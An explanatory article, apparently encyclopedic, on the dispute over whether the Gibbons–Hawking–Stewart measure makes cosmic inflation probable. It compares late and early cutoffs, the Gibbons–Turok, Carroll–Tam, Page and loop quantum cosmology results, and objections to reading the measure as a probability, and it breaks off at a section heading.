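# The probability of cosmic inflation and the dispute over the Gibbons–Hawking–Stewart measure

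## What inflation is meant to explain, and how the measure counts universes

Cosmic inflation is a proposed period in the very early universe when space expanded at an accelerating rate. In the standard models, the energy driving it comes from a scalar field φ, a quantity with a single value at each point of space. The field has kinetic energy when its value changes, and potential energy V(φ) that depends on the value itself. Expansion accelerates whenever φ̇², the square of the field's rate of change in time, is smaller than V(φ). The density of this potential energy barely falls as space grows, so while it dominates, the expansion rate stays nearly constant and distances grow exponentially. Cosmologists measure this growth in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by e (about 2.7). Explaining what astronomers observe requires about 50 to 60 e-folds, and 60 e-folds stretch every distance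 by a factor of roughly 10²⁶.

Cosmologists proposed inflation in the early 1980s to explain two features of the universe that the hot big bang model allowed but did not explain. The first is flatness. General relativity allows space to be curved, yet the observed density of the universe is very close to the critical value that makes space flat. In a universe of ordinary matter and radiation, any curvature becomes more important with time, so a universe this flat today must have begun flatter by many orders of magnitude. Cotsakis and Yefremov (2022), in *100 years of mathematical cosmology*, describe the problem as explaining why instabilities have not driven the density away from the critical value. The second feature is uniformity, which gives rise to the horizon problem. Radiation from opposite sides of the sky has almost the same temperature, although in the hot big bang model those regions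 were too far apart for anything, even light, to travel between them before the radiation set out. Inflation offers an explanation for both features. During 60 e-folds at a constant expansion rate, the share of curvature in the equation for that rate shrinks by a factor of e¹²⁰, about 10⁵², and a patch small enough to have reached a common temperature grows to contain everything now visible.

### Why the odds of inflation matter

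The hot big bang model allows a flat, uniform beginning. The complaint is that such a beginning looks improbable, so any answer must also involve probabilities. McCoy (2017), in *The implementation, interpretation, and justification of likelihoods in cosmology*, lists what the case for inflation needs. Flat and uniform beginnings must be unlikely without inflation, and inflation must generically lead to flatness and uniformity. Universes that inflate must not be unlikely, or must at least be more likely than the special beginnings they replace.

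Inflation starts only if the field's potential energy dominates over a large enough region. If hardly any possible universe meets that condition, inflation explains little, because we then have to ask why the field was in so rare a state instead of why the early universe was so flat. Gibbons and Turok (2008), in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, call this "potentially an Achilles' heel for inflation". Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, allow that one could take the initial state of the universe as a fact that needs no explanation. But then flatness and uniformity need no explanation either, which removes the original reason for proposing inflation. Most cosmologists think that observation has confirmed inflation's predictions for the small temperature variations in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the sky. This is evidence that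 inflation happened, but it doesn't show whether inflation was likely to happen.

To call a kind of universe rare, one needs a way of weighing sets of possible universes, and with a single universe to look at, no table of frequencies will supply it. In 1987 the Cambridge physicists Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart (GHS) proposed to take the weights from general relativity itself. They wanted to give a definite sense to statements such as "almost all cosmological models of a certain type have sufficient inflation". They set three conditions, which Gibbons and Turok restate:

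- The measure must be positive.
- It must depend only on the dynamics. Neither the way one slices a spacetime into moments nor the choice of variables may make a difference.
- It must respect the symmetries of the set of solutions, without any structure put in by hand, such as a limit at the Planck scale, where classical gravity is expected to fail.

The condition on variables rules out the obvious procedure of spreading weight evenly over the values of a variable such as φ. The variable φ³ labels the same states equally well, but spreading weight evenly over its values gives a different answer for how common a given set of universes is.

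### From four variables to an area

Ordinary mechanics has a measure that avoids this trouble. The state of a ball on a track consists of a position q and a momentum p, so its phase space is a plane. The Liouville measure of a set of states is the area it covers in that plane, with element dp dq. A system with n positions has a phase space of 2n dimensions, and the measure is the corresponding volume. By Liouville's theorem, a patch of states keeps the same volume as the states evolve under the laws of motion, though it may stretch into a thread or fold up. In Carroll and Tam's paraphrase, a given number of states at one time always evolves into the same number at any other.

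General relativity also has a phase space, though one with infinitely many dimensions, because space can be lumpy in infinitely many ways. GHS worked in minisuperspace, the simplified set of universes that are exactly alike at every place and in every direction. With one scalar field, two position-like variables remain: the field value φ and the scale factor a, the relative size of the universe. In units where 8πG = 1 (and the speed of light and Planck's constant are also 1), their momenta are

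p_a = −6aȧ and p_φ = a³φ̇.

Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, take space to have a finite volume, which in the flat case means a box whose opposite faces join up, and they scale the coordinates so that this volume is exactly a³. The assumption matters, since in an infinite flat space the absolute value of a would mean nothing. The four variables (a, p_a, φ, p_φ) then carry the form

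ω = dp_a∧da + dp_φ∧dφ,

where the wedge ∧ denotes an oriented area. Swapping the two sides of a wedge changes the sign, so the wedge of anything with itself is zero.

Most points in this four-dimensional space do not correspond to a universe at all. Einstein's equations impose a constraint, the Friedmann equation:

H² = ⅓(½φ̇² + V(φ)) − κ/a².

Here H = ȧ/a is the Hubble parameter, the rate of change of the scale factor a divided by a, and κ is −1, 0 or +1 for negatively curved, flat and positively curved space. The states that satisfy the constraint form a three-dimensional surface.

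That surface still overcounts. A history of a universe is a whole curve of states running through it, and two points on the same curve describe the same universe at different moments. To count each history once, one needs a slice that each curve crosses once. A fixed value of the Hubble parameter, H = H*, provides such a slice, because H changes at the rate

Ḣ = −½φ̇² + κ/a².

For flat and negatively curved universes the right-hand side is never positive, so H can only fall and no history returns to a value of H it has left. Fixing H within the constraint surface therefore gives a two-dimensional surface, the measure surface, on which each point represents one complete history. The GHS measure is the form ω restricted to this surface. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) presents the same two steps as the general procedure for counting solutions: restrict to the constraint, then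 to a surface that every solution meets once.

For a flat universe with the standard potential V = m²φ²/2, where m is the mass of the field, the restriction takes only a few lines. On the slice, p_a equals −6a²H*. Since H* is a constant, p_a depends on a alone, and dp_a∧da vanishes. The Friedmann equation fixes the speed of the field, φ̇ = ±√(6H*² − m²φ²), so p_φ = a³φ̇ depends on a and φ. Only its change with a survives the wedge with dφ, and that change is 3a²φ̇. Up to the constant factor 3, the measure is therefore

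√(6H*² − m²φ²) a² da dφ.

The square root is the speed of the field when the Hubble parameter equals H*. It is greatest at φ = 0, where all the energy is kinetic, and falls to zero at the largest allowed values of φ, where all the energy is potential. The measure therefore gives more weight, per unit of φ, to universes whose field is moving fast. Schiffrin and Wald point out that the zero at the ends is a real feature of the dynamics, because Ḣ is zero there and histories through those points run along the slice instead of cutting across it. The factor a² da is one third of the change in a³, the volume of space, so equal steps in volume get equal weight. Scale factors between 10 and 11 therefore count for far more than those between 1 and 2.

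The derivation does not single out one value of H*. Gibbons and Turok explain why the choice makes no difference by comparing the histories to magnetic field lines that fill the three-dimensional constraint surface, and the measure to magnetic flux. The lines do not begin or end inside the region, so the flux through any two surfaces is the same, provided the same lines cross both. This is Liouville's theorem applied to whole histories.

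The factor a² is essential to this result. Expansion acts on the field like friction, so histories that were far apart in φ and φ̇ draw together as the universe grows. If states were counted by φ and φ̇ alone, which might seem reasonable because the scale factor a does not affect how the field moves in a flat universe, the same set of universes would seem to shrink. The set keeps its measure because the histories spread out in the scale factor as they crowd together in φ and φ̇.

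In a positively curved universe, the Hubble parameter can rise for a time, so one history may cross the slice more than once, and ω assigns a negative weight to a crossing in the wrong direction. This appears to violate the positivity condition. Schiffrin and Wald show how to restore positivity for universes that expand out of a big bang and end in a collapse. Such a history crosses the slice an odd number of times, and if one includes every crossing, the weights add up to a positive total that does not depend on H*.

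### An infinite total

To turn the measure into a probability, one would divide the measure of the histories with some property by the measure of all histories, but the denominator causes difficulty. *Non-minimally coupled loop quantum inflation with inverse-volume corrections* (2026) still defines the probability of inflation this way, as the fraction of distinct histories that inflate by at least a chosen number of e-folds, with the caution that other measures can give different values.

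On the slice, the magnitude of the field φ cannot exceed √6 H*/m, because beyond that its potential energy alone would be more than the Friedmann equation allows. The integral over φ is 3πH*²/m, half the area of an ellipse. The scale factor a, however, can take any positive value. Universes with a below some value a_c have a total measure of πH*²a_c³/m for each of the two directions in which the field can be moving. This total grows without bound as a_c increases, so the universes larger than any given a_c have infinite measure.

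At first the measure seemed to favour inflation in simple models, and GHS interpreted it that way in 1987. Hawking and the physicist Don Page examined the infinity more closely in *How probable is inflation?* (1988). They studied a universe containing a massive scalar field, using what they called the Henneaux–Gibbons–Hawking–Stewart measure, a name that credits Marc Henneaux's 1983 paper as a precursor. They found that spreading probability evenly over the measure would make a nearly flat universe typical, because almost all of the measure lies at large a, where the curvature κ/a² is tiny. (Whether this removes the flatness problem is disputed.) They could not determine how probable inflation is, because the histories that inflate and those that do not both have infinite measure.

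In the flat case, whether a universe inflates depends on its field φ and not on its size a. The inflating histories therefore occupy certain ranges of φ and the others occupy the rest, with every value of a included in both sets. The measure of each set is a finite measure in φ multiplied by the same infinite integral over a. Their ratio is infinity divided by infinity, which has no value until one specifies how to take the limit, so the infinite factor can't simply be cancelled.

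Schiffrin and Wald illustrate this with the fraction of positive integers that are even. There are infinitely many even and infinitely many odd integers, so counting them doesn't give a fraction. One can instead list the integers, work out the fraction that are even among the first n entries, and let n grow. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, … gives 1/2. The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, with two odd numbers before each even one, gives 1/3, although it too contains every positive integer exactly once. A list with ninety-nine even numbers after each odd one gives 0.99, and for some lists the fraction never converges.

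Most people will feel that 1/2 is the right answer because the usual order of the integers is the natural one. They may be right, but they are adding a preference for that order, which the count itself does not supply. If one of the two sets were finite, its share would be zero under any ordering, and there would be no ambiguity. Hawking and Page showed that, for inflation, both sets of universes have infinite measure. In *Canonical measure and the flatness of a FRW universe*, David Coule likewise traces the ambiguity to the unlimited range of scale factors, and suggests that quantum cosmology might supply the missing information, for instance by requiring that the universe started small. Others have put a cutoff on the scale factor or the curvature, and have found inflation either almost certain or almost impossible, depending on the value of H at which they imposed the cutoff.

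## Two calculations from one measure: almost never and almost always

### Counting at the end of inflation

The case for "almost never" comes from Gibbons and Turok, whose paper circulated as a preprint in 2006 and appeared in 2008. They wanted a finite total without an arbitrary limit. The very large universes responsible for the infinity differ from one another only in how nearly flat they are. The curvature parameter, Ω_k = −κ/(a²H²), expresses this as the share of spatial curvature in the Friedmann equation. Beyond a certain size, Ω_k is too small for anyone to measure. Gibbons and Turok therefore treat all universes with |Ω_k| below some small limit ΔΩ_k as a single universe. On the slice H = H*, this caps the scale factor at

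a_max = 1/(H*√ΔΩ_k).

They place the slice near the end of inflation, where H has fallen to about m, and ask how many of the histories that cross it had inflated beforehand.

During inflation the friction of the expansion makes the field creep down its potential, which cosmologists call slow roll. One particular solution stays in slow roll all the way back to the Planck scale. For V = m²φ²/2 it is

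H_SR ≈ (mφ/√6)(1 + 1/(3φ²)),

where the leading term comes from the potential energy and the small correction from the kinetic energy. A history that inflated for a long time must end up very close to this solution. To find out how close, one follows a neighbouring history backwards.

In a flat universe φ̇ = −2 dH/dφ, so the Friedmann equation becomes an equation for H as a function of φ:

H² = V/3 + (2/3)(dH/dφ)².

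Suppose that the neighbouring history has the Hubble parameter H + δH at the same φ. The potential is the same for both histories, so to first order

H δH = (2/3)(dH/dφ)(dδH/dφ).

Let N be the number of e-folds, counted backwards from the end of inflation. As the field climbs back up its potential, dN/dφ = H/|φ̇| = H/(2 dH/dφ). Substituting this into the previous line gives

dδH/dN = 3δH.

Expansion dilutes any excess speed of the field as 1/a³, so the deviation grows by a factor of e³, about 20, for every e-fold into the past. The derivation does not assume slow roll and holds for any inflationary potential.

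A history drops out of slow roll when its deviation becomes as large as the kinetic correction in H_SR. For the quadratic potential N ≈ φ²/4, which makes that correction of order m/√N. To have inflated for N e-folds, a history must therefore lie within about (m/√N)e^(−3N) of the slow-roll solution at the end, whereas the histories on the slice cover a range of order m. The share that inflated is

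P(N) ≈ N^(−1/2) e^(−3N),

up to a numerical factor. For 60 e-folds the exponential is exp(−180), or about 10⁻⁷⁸. Gibbons and Turok put the chance of inflation reaching all the way back to the Planck density at around exp(−10¹²).

In the remaining histories, the field's speed at the end of inflation doesn't quite match slow roll. If the field is moving slightly too fast, its kinetic energy grows rapidly as one goes back in time and far exceeds its potential energy. If it is moving slightly too slowly, it stops on the way back, reverses direction and then speeds up. In both cases, kinetic energy dominated the early universe.

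The best argument for this result is that the share of histories that inflated for long stays close to e^(−3N) even if one counts later or chooses a different ΔΩ_k. After inflation the field oscillates about the minimum of its potential, and each history has its own phase of oscillation. At late times the measure gives equal weight to equal ranges of phase. The histories that inflated for long all have almost the same phase, so their share is small. That share barely changes with time because the phase difference between neighbouring histories soon becomes constant.

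Gibbons and Turok admit that an early count can reverse the answer, since most histories inflate if H* is large enough and ΔΩ_k small enough. They distrust that result because it depends strongly on ΔΩ_k, and because they see no reason to decide at the Planck time rather than today which universes count as distinguishable. They add that a late measure seems appropriate for anthropic approaches, which select universes by their late state. They do not claim to have shown that their measure is unique "or even physically relevant".

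### Counting near the Planck scale

Carroll and Tam object that almost all universes are nearly flat, so merging these into one and concentrating on the rest means "throwing away almost all the solutions". They also suspect that the rule is biased against inflation, since discarding very flat universes discards the ones that inflated. Page (2011), in *Finite Canonical Measure for Nonsingular Cosmologies*, doubted the merger because the merged universes have enormously different volumes, and it is not clear why they should count as the same. He also reported that Turok had by then abandoned the approach for another, which still gave a probability of roughly exp(−3N).

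Carroll and Tam do the opposite and keep only the flat universes. They smooth out the infinite peak of the measure at Ω_k = 0, normalise, and then let the smoothed region shrink to nothing. All the weight ends up at exactly zero curvature. What remains is a finite distribution over φ, proportional to the speed of the field on the slice. (Their further conclusion, that the flatness problem is an illusion, is a separate matter.)

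For the massive field, they count histories at H* = 1/√3 in Planck units, where initial conditions might plausibly be set. They find numerically that when the field starts out moving towards larger φ, the universe inflates by more than 60 e-folds unless φ starts between −24 and 6. This range is not centred on zero because the field moves about nine units before friction slows it down. The field can start anywhere between about −470,000 and 470,000, so the range that gives too little inflation is a tiny part of the total. Weighted by the measure, the fraction of histories that inflate enough is 0.99996.

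That figure requires a field mass of m = 3 × 10⁻⁶. Carroll and Tam's paper has 3 × 10⁻³, which would give only about 0.96, but Schiffrin and Wald confirmed that this mass is a typo.

An early count doesn't always favour inflation. Carroll and Tam also tried a cosine potential, V = Λ⁴(1 + cos(φ/f)), where Λ sets the height of the potential and f its width. They counted at H* ≈ 10⁻⁶, far below the Planck scale but high enough for the total energy to be twice the maximum of the potential. Only a field that starts near the top of the potential inflates for long enough. For their choice of f, about five times the reduced Planck mass, those starting values make up roughly a fifth of the available range. The field also moves more slowly near the top, so the measure gives those values less weight, and the probability comes to 0.171. Carroll and Tam call both results "of dubious physical relevance",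 since real universes are not perfectly uniform.

Remmen and Carroll (2014), in *How Many e-Folds Should We Expect from High-Scale Inflation?*, asked instead for the average amount of inflation. For a quadratic potential extended up to the Planck scale they found 2 × 10¹⁰ e-folds, with a probability of only about 10⁻¹³ of getting fewer than 50. For cosine potentials the average grows roughly as the square of f:

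| Width f (GeV) | Expected e-folds |
|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10¹⁸ (the reduced Planck mass) | fewer than 1 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 32 |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 50 |

A field resting close enough to the top of a cosine potential could drive inflation for any length of time, but the measure gives such histories very little weight.

These numbers come from a slightly different measure than Carroll and Tam's. Remmen and Carroll leave out the scale factor and look for a density over φ and φ̇ that the flat-space equations conserve. On the Planck-scale slice, their density weights each value of φ in proportion to φ², so it gives very little weight to the small values at which inflation fails. This is why their probability of failure is so much lower than Carroll and Tam's 0.00004. For a cosine potential with the same f as Carroll and Tam's, Remmen and Carroll's formula gives a probability of about 0.13 for 60 e-folds,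 not far from 0.171.

Conservation alone does not determine such a density, because multiplying a conserved density by any quantity that stays constant along each history gives another conserved density. Remmen and Carroll narrow the choice by requiring the density to be smooth away from the slow-roll solution and to vary sensibly with H. Their approach therefore relies on these extra conditions instead of a cutoff on a.

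Part of Remmen and Carroll's motivation has since disappeared. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole reported a polarisation pattern in the microwave background that looked like the imprint of gravitational waves from inflation. A joint analysis with the Planck satellite team in 2015 showed that dust in our own galaxy could account for most of the signal. Quadratic inflation predicts gravitational waves with a strength of about 0.13 to 0.16 relative to the density variations. In 2021 the BICEP/Keck collaboration set an upper limit of 0.036, so the simple quadratic model is no longer a credible description of our universe. The cosine models that do best under Remmen and Carroll's measure are also disfavoured, because at large f their predictions approach those of the quadratic model. The quadratic potential is still used in this debate as a worked example, and the disagreement about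 the cutoff doesn't depend on it.

### How the cutoff decides the answer

Schiffrin and Wald obtained both answers from one integral. They considered a flat universe with a quadratic potential, capped the scale factor at a_c on the slice H = H*, computed the fraction of histories that inflate, and let a_c grow without limit. They changed only H* between the two calculations.

Take the early slice first, with m = 3 × 10⁻⁶, H* = 1/√3 and N = 60. In their approximation, a history inflates by at least N e-folds if |φ| exceeds 2√N, here about 15.5. The cap on a treats inflating and non-inflating histories alike, so it cancels from the ratio. The remaining integral over φ gives

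P(N) ≈ 1 − (4/π)√(2m²N/(3H*²)) ≈ 1 − 0.00004,

which is Carroll and Tam's 0.99996.

Two universes with the same volume on the early slice can have very different volumes at H ≈ m, where the cap is now placed. If φ starts near zero, the universe never inflates. Its volume grows in inverse proportion to H while kinetic energy dominates, so it has increased by a factor of roughly 2 × 10⁵ by the time H reaches m. If φ starts just above 15.5, the volume first grows by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴, and then 60 e-folds of inflation multiply it by e¹⁸⁰, or 1.5 × 10⁷⁸. The inflating universe's final volume is about 2 × 10⁷⁷ times that of the other, so it would have had to start that many times smaller to fit under the same late cap. Because the measure gives equal weight to equal steps in volume, its weight falls by the same factor.

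In general, a late cap a_c corresponds to an early cap of about

a_c (mφ/√6)^(1/3) e^(−φ²/4),

where the last factor is e^(−N). The measure involves the cube of this cap. Integrating over all φ above 2√N then gives a share proportional to e^(−3N), in agreement with Gibbons and Turok apart from the factor N^(−1/2), which a more accurate count of e-folds restores. (In print, Schiffrin and Wald's result also contains a term e^(−9m²/2). The exponent should read −9/(2m²), which makes the term negligible.)

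Most of the inflating histories in the early count have φ in the tens or hundreds of thousands and inflate for billions of e-folds. A late cap removes an even larger share of these than of histories with 60 e-folds. Almost all of the few inflating histories that survive barely reached the required amount of inflation.

This calculation also shows that the argument about flat universes is irrelevant. Schiffrin and Wald's histories are all exactly flat, the kind Carroll and Tam want to keep, and the late count still gives e^(−3N). Carroll and Tam were right to suspect that a late cutoff penalises inflation, but keeping the flat universes does not remove that penalty, and their own answer depends on counting early.

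These results are consistent with Liouville's theorem, because "all universes smaller than a_c" selects a very different set of histories at a late time than at an early one. In *Comments on the Canonical Measure in Cosmology*, Kaya (2012) found that when Gibbons and Turok's cap is carried back to earlier times, the single limit on a becomes one that varies with φ and is far stricter for inflating histories. Kaya thinks this weakens the claim that the cap is natural. The same objection applies equally to a uniform early cap, which, carried forward, allows inflating universes to become vastly larger than the rest. Kaya also notes that Carroll and Tam's procedure is not invariant under the flow of histories, so their answer depends on the value of H.

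### Letting physics choose the surface

If the measure does not determine when to impose the cutoff, other physics might. Kaya proposed counting universes at a fixed scale factor and limiting H instead. Classical gravity fails near the Planck scale, which gives a physical reason to limit H but not the scale factor. At a fixed scale factor, the measure is proportional to area in the plane of φ and φ̇, and the limit H ≤ H_c restricts the states to a finite ellipse. The states already in slow roll form a thin strip along its long axis. Kaya took the fraction of the ellipse's area inside the strip as the probability of inflation and obtained a value of order m/H_c, about 10⁻⁶.

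Kaya's calculation leaves out most of the universes that inflate, because a state outside the strip can enter it later. In both Carroll and Tam's and Schiffrin and Wald's calculations, a fast-moving field soon slows down, and if φ is large the universe then inflates. Kaya's figure is better read as the share of universes that are in slow roll at the moment of counting. Including those that enter slow roll later reduces the area that fails to produce 60 e-folds to about one part in 100,000 of the ellipse. Kaya's slice then gives nearly the same answer as an early slice of constant H.

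Page looked for a class of universes whose total measure is finite. He considered positively curved universes with a massive scalar field and a positive cosmological constant, which is a constant energy density of empty space that drives expansion at late times. Among these he kept only the ones that have neither a big bang nor a big crunch. They contract from infinite size, bounce and expand forever. One can count each universe at its smallest size, and the cosmological constant sets an upper bound on that size, so the total measure is finite without a cutoff.

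With the observed cosmological constant, only about 10⁻⁵⁶ of Page's measure belongs to universes that inflate. Almost all the rest belongs to nearly empty universes, in which the field's energy density never exceeds twice that of the cosmological constant. A universe denser than that at its bounce must inflate by at least 44 e-folds to avoid collapsing again. Among universes that were once appreciably denser than empty space, inflation is therefore practically guaranteed.

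Page's measure also gives long inflation far more weight than Gibbons and Turok's does. The share of universes with at least N e-folds falls only as N^(−1/2), rather than as e^(−3N). Of the universes that inflate by at least 44 e-folds, more than four fifths reach 60 under Page's law. Under Gibbons and Turok's, the fraction is about 10⁻²¹, so nearly every universe that inflated would have done so by the bare minimum, and its curvature would probably be visible. Page's law avoids that conflict with observation, but his calculation covers only universes that neither begin nor end in a singularity. It leaves out universes that expand steadily from a big bang, as ours may have done, which still have infinite measure.

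Loop quantum cosmology applies ideas from loop quantum gravity, one approach to a quantum theory of spacetime, to very simple universes. It replaces the big bang with a bounce at a fixed maximum density, and this bounce provides a surface on which to count histories. Abhay Ashtekar and David Sloan did so in *Probability of Inflation in Loop Quantum Cosmology* (2011). For a quadratic potential, they found that the probability of enough inflation to match the microwave background data of the time was very close to one. They handled the infinite range of the scale factor a by treating a change of scale in a flat universe as a relabelling of coordinates, with no physical meaning. Kaya objects that size does have physical meaning in a flat space of finite volume.

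In *On the Measure Problem in Slow Roll Inflation and Loop Quantum Cosmology* (2011), Alejandro Corichi and Asieh Karami traced the conflict with Gibbons and Turok to the choice of where to set initial conditions, and defended the bounce as the natural place. In *Inflationary Attractors and Their Measures* (2014), Corichi and Sloan argued that histories crowd onto the slow-roll solution because they spread out in volume.

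The bounce is an early surface, so applying the measure there gives a high probability of inflation, as it does on other early surfaces. If loop quantum cosmology is right, it provides a physical reason for choosing the bounce. But a universe that bounces was contracting beforehand, and the measure also allows the weight to be spread evenly over states in that earlier phase. Choosing the bounce therefore requires the further assumption that initial conditions are, in effect, drawn there.

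## Whether the measure gives probabilities at all

Even if physics singled out the bounce, or some other surface, as the right place to count, the result would be only a share of the measure. To read a share of 0.99996 as a probability, one has to assume that sets of histories with equal measure are equally probable. Carroll and Tam acknowledge that this step "requires some additional assumption". Physicists routinely make the same assumption about a box of gas, where it gives correct predictions.

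### Why the assumption works for a gas

If a gas eventually explores all the states that its energy allows, the share of time it spends in any region of those states equals that region's share of the Liouville measure, by a theorem of George Birkhoff. The measure therefore gives the probability of finding the gas in a given condition at a random moment. Visiting every state would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the gas's visible condition stops depending on how it started much sooner, once its molecules have had time to collide and cross the box many times.

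Schiffrin and Wald stress that this justification rests on the dynamics of the gas, because "nothing can be derived from ignorance". They argue that the universe on large scales does not meet the conditions for it. A density ripple about as long as the Hubble radius, the distance light travels in roughly the age of the universe, takes about that long to change appreciably. Waiting longer would not help, because the expansion changes the conditions under which the ripple evolves. No system can adequately explore a phase space of infinite measure in any amount of time.

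Gravity also interferes with equilibrium on smaller scales. Point particles that attract one another by Newtonian gravity never reach equilibrium, even in a closed box. Groups of them bind more and more tightly, which releases energy and heats the system, and nothing in the Newtonian equations stops the process. In general relativity, black holes would eventually form and stop it, but only after far longer than the universe has existed.

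The state of a system that has not equilibrated still depends on how it began. Schiffrin and Wald conclude that the measure can supply probabilities only if the universe's initial conditions were drawn at random from it. They compare this to a blindfolded creator throwing darts at a board of possible universes, and say that this assumption "has the status of an unsupported hypothesis". The philosopher Erik Curiel agrees, and in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2015) he says that it does not even deserve to be called a hypothesis.

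### Indifference as a substitute

Carroll and Tam defend the measure differently, using Laplace's principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable if nothing favours one over another. The Liouville measure is the only one that arises naturally on phase space, so without further information they assign probability in proportion to it. Gibbons and Turok rely on the same principle, despite their doubts about the measure's physical relevance. Carroll and Tam add that claims of fine-tuning make no sense without some measure.

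They may be right about what we lose without a measure, but that isn't evidence for the GHS measure. McCoy points out that GHS themselves had doubts in 1987 about giving every model equal weight. McCoy also notes that no even distribution exists when the total measure is infinite, so getting probabilities requires a weighting that the principle does not supply. Carroll has since accepted part of this criticism. In a later essay that McCoy quotes, Carroll calls the procedure he used with Tam "faulty" because its result depends on the surface chosen for the count.

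For McCoy, a finite total would not be enough to make the measure a probability either. We know almost nothing about what set the initial conditions, so we have no reason to think that the process made them all equally likely. For gases, we can test the assumption of a uniform distribution against observed frequencies. We observe only one universe, so we have no frequencies to test against, and any measure that gives our universe a nonzero probability fits the evidence, including one that gives it probability 1.

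McCoy also argues that statistical mechanics, as physicists use it, does not assign the kind of probability that cosmologists want. Physicists take the large-scale starting condition of a gas as given, for instance that all the gas was in one half of the box, and assign probabilities to the arrangements of molecules compatible with it. They do not assign a probability to the starting condition itself, but the probability of inflation concerns the large-scale starting condition of the universe. The measure does give the odds of large-scale fluctuations in a gas, such as a slight excess of molecules on the left, but only for a gas that has equilibrated, so using these odds to answer McCoy leads back to Schiffrin and Wald's objection.

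These arguments apply to a single universe that obeys classical physics. McCoy allows that a well-supported theory of quantum gravity, or of many universes, might describe a random process by which universes begin. Such a process would give probabilities a physical meaning, but those probabilities would not have to follow the Liouville measure.

### Universes that are not uniform

The calculations so far assume perfectly uniform universes, which make up a vanishingly small part of the full phase space. The share of histories that inflate may differ greatly between these universes and nearly uniform ones. Schiffrin and Wald compare this to drawing a line across a patch of yellow and red, where most of the line may run through yellow even though most of the patch is red.

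Carroll and Tam estimated how much non-uniformity matters by starting at a late time and working backwards. They considered universes filled with matter and radiation, and treated the irregularities as ripples, or modes, each with its own wavelength and direction. They described each mode by its fractional excess of density, δ, and its gravitational potential, Φ.

They first required both numbers to be no larger than 10⁻⁵ at matter-radiation equality, when matter and radiation had equal densities. That limit is roughly the size of the temperature variations in the microwave background. They then asked what share of these universes had also been smooth at the end of inflation, which they placed at a temperature of 10¹⁶ GeV. They counted a universe as smooth then if both numbers were below 1, which is a lenient test because inflation would leave much smaller ripples.

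A long ripple in this period has a constant part and a part that decays as 1/η³. Here η is conformal time, which grows in proportion to the scale factor while radiation dominates. Between the end of inflation and equality, η increases by a factor of more than 10²⁵, so the decaying part shrinks by a factor of about 10⁷⁶. Because the measure is conserved, a given area in the plane of Φ and δ has about 10⁷⁶ times less measure at the earlier time than at the later one. The early test allows an area of about 1 and the late test an area of 10⁻¹⁰, so the ratio of the early measure to the late one is 10⁻⁷⁶ × 10¹⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁶, for each mode.

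At equality, the region we can now observe was about 100 Hubble radii across. Counting only ripples at least as long as the Hubble radius gives 100³, or about 10⁶, modes. All of them must pass the early test, so the share of universes that could have inflated is (10⁻⁶⁶) to the power 10⁶, or 10^(−6.6×10⁷).

Carroll and Tam meant this as an overestimate, since they left out all the shorter ripples. It is also too high because the early test allows the constant part of a ripple to be as large as 1, which the late test would reject. Counting only universes that pass both tests lowers the share to about 10⁻⁷¹ per mode. These corrections matter far less than whether to include the decaying parts, which cosmologists often ignore. Carroll and Tam kept them because a theory of initial conditions should explain why they were initially small. Unless there is a reason to exclude them, almost every universe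 that was smooth at equality was extremely lumpy earlier.

Schiffrin and Wald took another route and corrected the GHS measure itself. They gave each uniform universe extra weight for the slightly non-uniform universes around it. They kept n modes of density ripples and 2n modes of gravitational waves, which come in two polarisations. A fixed range of ripple sizes occupies a phase-space volume proportional to a for each density mode and to a³ for each gravitational-wave mode, which makes a⁷ for each unit of n. For a flat universe with the quadratic potential, the corrected measure is proportional to

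[a⁷H*³/(6H*² − m²φ²)]ⁿ √(6H*² − m²φ²) a² da dφ.

The new factor is largest where |φ| is near its maximum, and those universes inflate the most. An early count therefore gives a probability even closer to 1 than before. (For n of 2 or more the weight becomes infinite at the ends of the range, and Schiffrin and Wald remove this with an extra limit on how fast the ripples in the field may change.) For a late count they find

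P(N) ~ exp(−(3+7n)N).

With n = 1 and 60 e-folds this is exp(−600), about 10⁻²⁶¹, compared with about 10⁻⁷⁸ for exactly uniform universes. Including the ripples therefore widens the gap between the early and late answers and makes the total measure grow faster at large a.

The 7n in the exponent depends on when the ripples must be small. It appears if inflating universes must already be nearly uniform before inflation, when a is smaller by a factor of about e^N, and are compared with all universes that are nearly uniform afterwards. Requiring uniformity before inflation is reasonable, because inflation cannot begin in a very lumpy region. If universes need only be nearly uniform at the end of inflation, the factor a⁷ⁿ is the same for inflating and non-inflating universes of equal size, so it cancels and the exponent returns to 3N.

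### Which ripples to count

Any such calculation needs a limit on n, and expansion makes the limit hard to define. If the calculation excludes all ripples shorter than the Planck length, expansion keeps stretching new ones past the limit, and the phase space gains dimensions as the universe grows. Liouville's theorem doesn't apply to a phase space whose dimension changes. If the calculation instead follows a fixed set of ripples as they stretch, some that are now astronomically long may have been shorter than the Planck length before inflation, and the equations behind the measure can't be trusted at such lengths.

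Carroll and Tam assume that the number of possible states stays constant. They reason that if the expansion of today's universe were reversed, no two of its possible microscopic states could evolve into the same state, so a small universe must have as many states available as a large one. Most of the small universe's states would contain black holes or extreme curvature and could not be described as ripples on smooth space. Carroll and Tam report that Lev Kofman, Andrei Linde and Viatcheslav Mukhanov disagree and think there are far fewer allowed initial states than later ones. Settling the matter would probably require a quantum theory of gravity.

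Keeping every ripple, however short, leads to a different problem, which is Curiel's main subject. Curiel wants a measure on universes to behave like volume in ordinary space, which stays the same when a region is moved without changing its shape. Adding the same small perturbation to every universe in a set should likewise leave the set's measure unchanged. No useful measure can do this when there are infinitely many independent modes. A ball in an infinite-dimensional space has room for infinitely many separate smaller balls of equal size. These smaller balls must all have the same measure, so if the large ball has finite measure, each small one must have measure zero. Any region that a countable number of small balls can cover must then have measure zero too.

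The theorem rules out only non-trivial measures that shifts leave unchanged, though Curiel sometimes writes as if it ruled out every non-trivial measure on infinite-dimensional spaces. Bell-curve distributions over infinitely many modes exist, but they make some sizes of ripple more probable than others, and that choice needs a justification. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the GHS measure, which covers a finite-dimensional set of universes. Curiel objects to that measure because its total is infinite and it lacks a physical justification. He adds that his arguments don't prove the cosmologists' conclusions wrong, only that their present arguments give little reason for confidence in them.

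### The ice cube

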